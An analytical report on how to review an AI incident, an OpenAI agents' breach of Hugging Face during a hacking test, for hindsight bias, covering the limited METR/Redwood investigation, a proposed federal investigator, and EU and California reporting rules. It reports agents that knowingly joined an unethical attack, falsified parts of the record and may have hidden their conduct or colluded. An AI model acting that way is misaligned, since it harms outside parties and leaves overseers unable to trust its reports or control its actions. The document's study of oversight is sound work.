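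Knowing the outcome can bias expert reviewers too. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. Each case had two versions, one with a temporary injury and one with a permanent injury. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

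*Postdiction*, a later review of how events reshape earlier perceptions and judgments, calls hindsight bias robust and difficult to correct. But in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people did correct for it. Those who first judged an outcome under hindsight instructions gave it an average probability of 58.9%. The same people then averaged 49.2% under foresight instructions, close to the overall foresight average of 49.5%. Lowering an estimate on a questionnaire may be easier than clearing somebody of blame after real damage.

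Hindsight can also make outcomes seem less foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as 12.6 points less foreseeable on average after learning them, but their memory of what they had expected moved 7.2 points toward what happened. A reviewer therefore can't correct for hindsight by subtracting a standard amount. The memory effect also makes interviews an unreliable source of past forecasts, because staff who remember being more worried than they were will make the lab's forecast look better than it was.

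### Who gains from each verdict

Calling an event unforeseeable excuses the people who ran the system, much as an uncontrollable planning variance excuses a manager. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach an "unprecedented cyber incident," according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but an unprecedented event can still be foreseeable. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Fortune, 2026) notes that safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years and that many people had dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. OpenAI couldn't have known from a general warning which test to stop, though. METR's May forecast and the observations of OpenAI's own staff are much better evidence that it could have foreseen the breach.

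Calling an incident a configuration slip protects the product and the risk assessment, because a company can fix a setting without admitting that it misjudged its model. Anthropic reached a similar verdict in July, describing its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it later published experiments that weakened this reading. A company's interest in a verdict is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is wrong.

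Critics have incentives too. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* attributes the breach to OpenAI's choices: it built the model, set the conditions of the test and intentionally left off the safeguards meant to contain it. This supports the case for tougher oversight, but the claim about safeguards is overstated, since OpenAI still had a sandbox to contain its agents. These choices were part of the plan, so they point to forecast error rather than execution failure.

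Some people propose remedies before anyone knows the cause. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, two members of Congress had introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a dangerous model. A politician who has already proposed a remedy has a reason to prefer the diagnosis that fits it, though the power to shut down a model may be worth having whatever caused this breach.

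Forecasters also have a stake in what a review concludes about their forecasts. Cotra co-led the METR report that had warned of rogue deployments, then helped investigate an incident that appeared to confirm the warning. There is no sign that this affected the findings, but reviewers should not normally assess forecasts they helped write.

### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

The simplest protection against hindsight bias is to judge people from documents dated before the incident. The experiments on memory support this, because people's recollections of a forecast shift toward the outcome, while a dated copy stays the same. But the person who selects the documents usually knows what happened, so they should collect everything the team had on the risk during a fixed period, including reassuring test results.

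A lab can also ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to make the forecast again. The hindsight experiments support this fairly directly, since their uninformed groups gave different answers from the groups that knew the outcome. Finding an AI expert who hasn't heard of the Hugging Face breach will be hard, but most incidents are less well known.

Suppose a lab gives a panel that doesn't know the outcomes the files on ten launches, one of which led to an incident, and asks for the chance of an incident after each. If the panel rates all ten at about 2%, the file on the launch that led to the incident contained no sign of unusual risk. If the panel gives that launch 20%, the original team probably missed something. The files have to be equally detailed, or the longest one will show which launch led to the incident.

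When no uninformed reviewer is available, writing down reasons for other outcomes may help. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case with several possible diagnoses. Those who knew the supposedly correct diagnosis overestimated how obvious it was, but less so if they had to write a reason for each possibility. Warning people about the bias seems less reliable. In the flood study, a third group received instructions meant to counter hindsight, and its verdicts were no different from those of the ordinary trial group.

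The reviewer should settle the ex post standard before deciding who is to blame. Otherwise the reviewer can easily fit the standard to the verdict, treating the monitor's catch rate as a commitment if that blames the operators or as an assumption if that blames the forecasters. The best evidence comes from research on hiring. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found that people choosing a police chief redefined the qualifications that mattered to suit the male candidate. When people committed to their criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared. An incident reviewer could similarly record which quantities were assumptions, and the order in which to correct the faults, before seeing whose error each choice would make larger.

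A lab can also have different people judge the forecast and its execution. The team that wrote the risk assessment gains if the reviewer blames the execution, and the operators gain if the reviewer blames the forecast, so neither should judge both. The case for this measure rests more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments. Somebody also has to combine the two reviews, because harmful actions that needed both faults could otherwise be counted twice or not at all. In the second lab, 28 of the 39 extra harmful actions were of this kind.

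### The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how access shapes what reviewers can find. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between July 30 and August 16. OpenAI chose the period they would cover, June 26 to July 13. On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions from METR's investigation framework, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed.

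The questions covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they hid their conduct or worked together. The agreement excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Almost all the data came from July 7 or later, after the warnings of late May and June. The investigators could therefore learn much about how far the agents' behavior departed from OpenAI's expectations, but very little about whether its staff had followed the safety plan. With this scope, even skilled and honest investigators can find forecast error much more easily than execution failure.

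The extra visits changed what the investigators found. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On August 3 they proposed a broader set, but OpenAI preferred to proceed with the existing data because collecting more would take time. OpenAI later calculated that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit it provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the investigators already had, and this brought the share to just over 90%. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of the record, so a review that ended on schedule would have missed it.

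OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, although the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

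The investigators defend these terms. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They acknowledge that these concerns affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for opening an unfinished investigation and consider it a strong precedent.

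Critics object that a review on these terms isn't independent. OpenAI controlled the scope and the evidence, could redact the result, and can decide whether to invite the same people again. The objection is persuasive about what the investigation left out but less so about what it found, since the investigators published plenty that was embarrassing to OpenAI, including that hundreds of its agents had knowingly joined an attack they considered unethical. But readers can't tell which judgment calls the investigators would have made differently without the concern about future access.

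The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The definition is useful here, although it was written for other kinds of outside review. Wijk and colleagues probably meet the financial test, since the credits paid for the work rather than the people doing it. Operational dependence is harder to rule out because METR needs companies' cooperation for much of what it does.

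### A federal investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in The Guardian that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had done so with OpenAI's consent (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). To remove that dependence, they propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can require airlines to preserve wreckage and records.

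To protect developers, Arnold and Llerena propose that investigations begin only after a clearly defined trigger, cover only the incident, and give some confidential information legal protection. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a separate group of AI policy, safety and research leaders asked the administration for an independent investigation of this breach, supported by independent auditors.

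An investigator with these powers could have asked for the on-call instructions of June 27 and for whatever OpenAI's team wrote in late May. Those documents would probably settle most of the open questions about execution failure. The investigator could also criticize a company without worrying about being invited back. A trigger would need careful wording, because investigators who may look only at the days of an attack will miss the earlier warnings, as the July investigation did.

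A federal AI investigator with legal powers would still be prone to hindsight, because it would know the outcome, just as crash investigators know that the plane crashed. It would therefore need dated documents and forecasters who haven't been told what happened. US law does reduce the incentive to fight over a verdict, because it bars people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence.

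### What the law requires in an incident report

Neither Europe's code nor California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires an incident report to compare the event with the developer's earlier risk assessment. The table draws on the code's final text, Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute, and the deadlines in a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

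| | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First report due | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury |
| Contents | Nine items, including the harm, the chain of events and a root cause analysis | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
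| Earlier forecast held by the authorities | A full report on each model, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise | Summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Comparison of the two required | No | No |

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen. They must also send an update on any unresolved case every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

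The root cause analysis comes closest to what a reviewer needs. It has to cover any failures or circumventions of the company's safeguards. A failure may be an execution failure, while a circumvention usually means the safeguard was weaker than the company expected. But Ezell and colleagues, writing about the code's third draft, noted that the EU hadn't explained how to conduct such an analysis or what information to use. The final text lists some contributing factors to include but still gives no method.

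Other parts of the European Commission's code contain most of the missing comparison. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must report why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report therefore contains a dated conditional forecast. The company must update the report, and record how and why, if one of those conditions occurs or if a serious incident or near miss gives it reason to think its explanation has been materially undermined.

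Companies must also assess their whole safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or they aren't following it. The assessment covers separately whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, with reasons for any departure. This is nearly the distinction between forecast error and execution failure, but the code applies it to the framework as a whole and doesn't require a verdict on each incident.

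A European official could therefore compare the documents, if the office has enough staff. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, the experts who led the code's drafting supported expanding the EU's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

California's authorities would have less information for comparing a developer's risk forecast with what happened. The California Legislature's bill *Artificial intelligence models* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The incident report needs only a "short and plain" description of the incident. A "low risk" summary and a paragraph about a breach wouldn't show whether the forecast was wrong or staff had switched off a safeguard. Outsiders can't easily make the comparison either,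 because California exempts the incident reports from its public records law.

Adding the comparison to the forms would be simple. A developer could quote its last forecast before the incident, list the conditions attached to it and state which of them had held. Companies may resist, since admitting that a forecast was wrong is more damaging than providing a timeline. The code specifies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal cautions in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.
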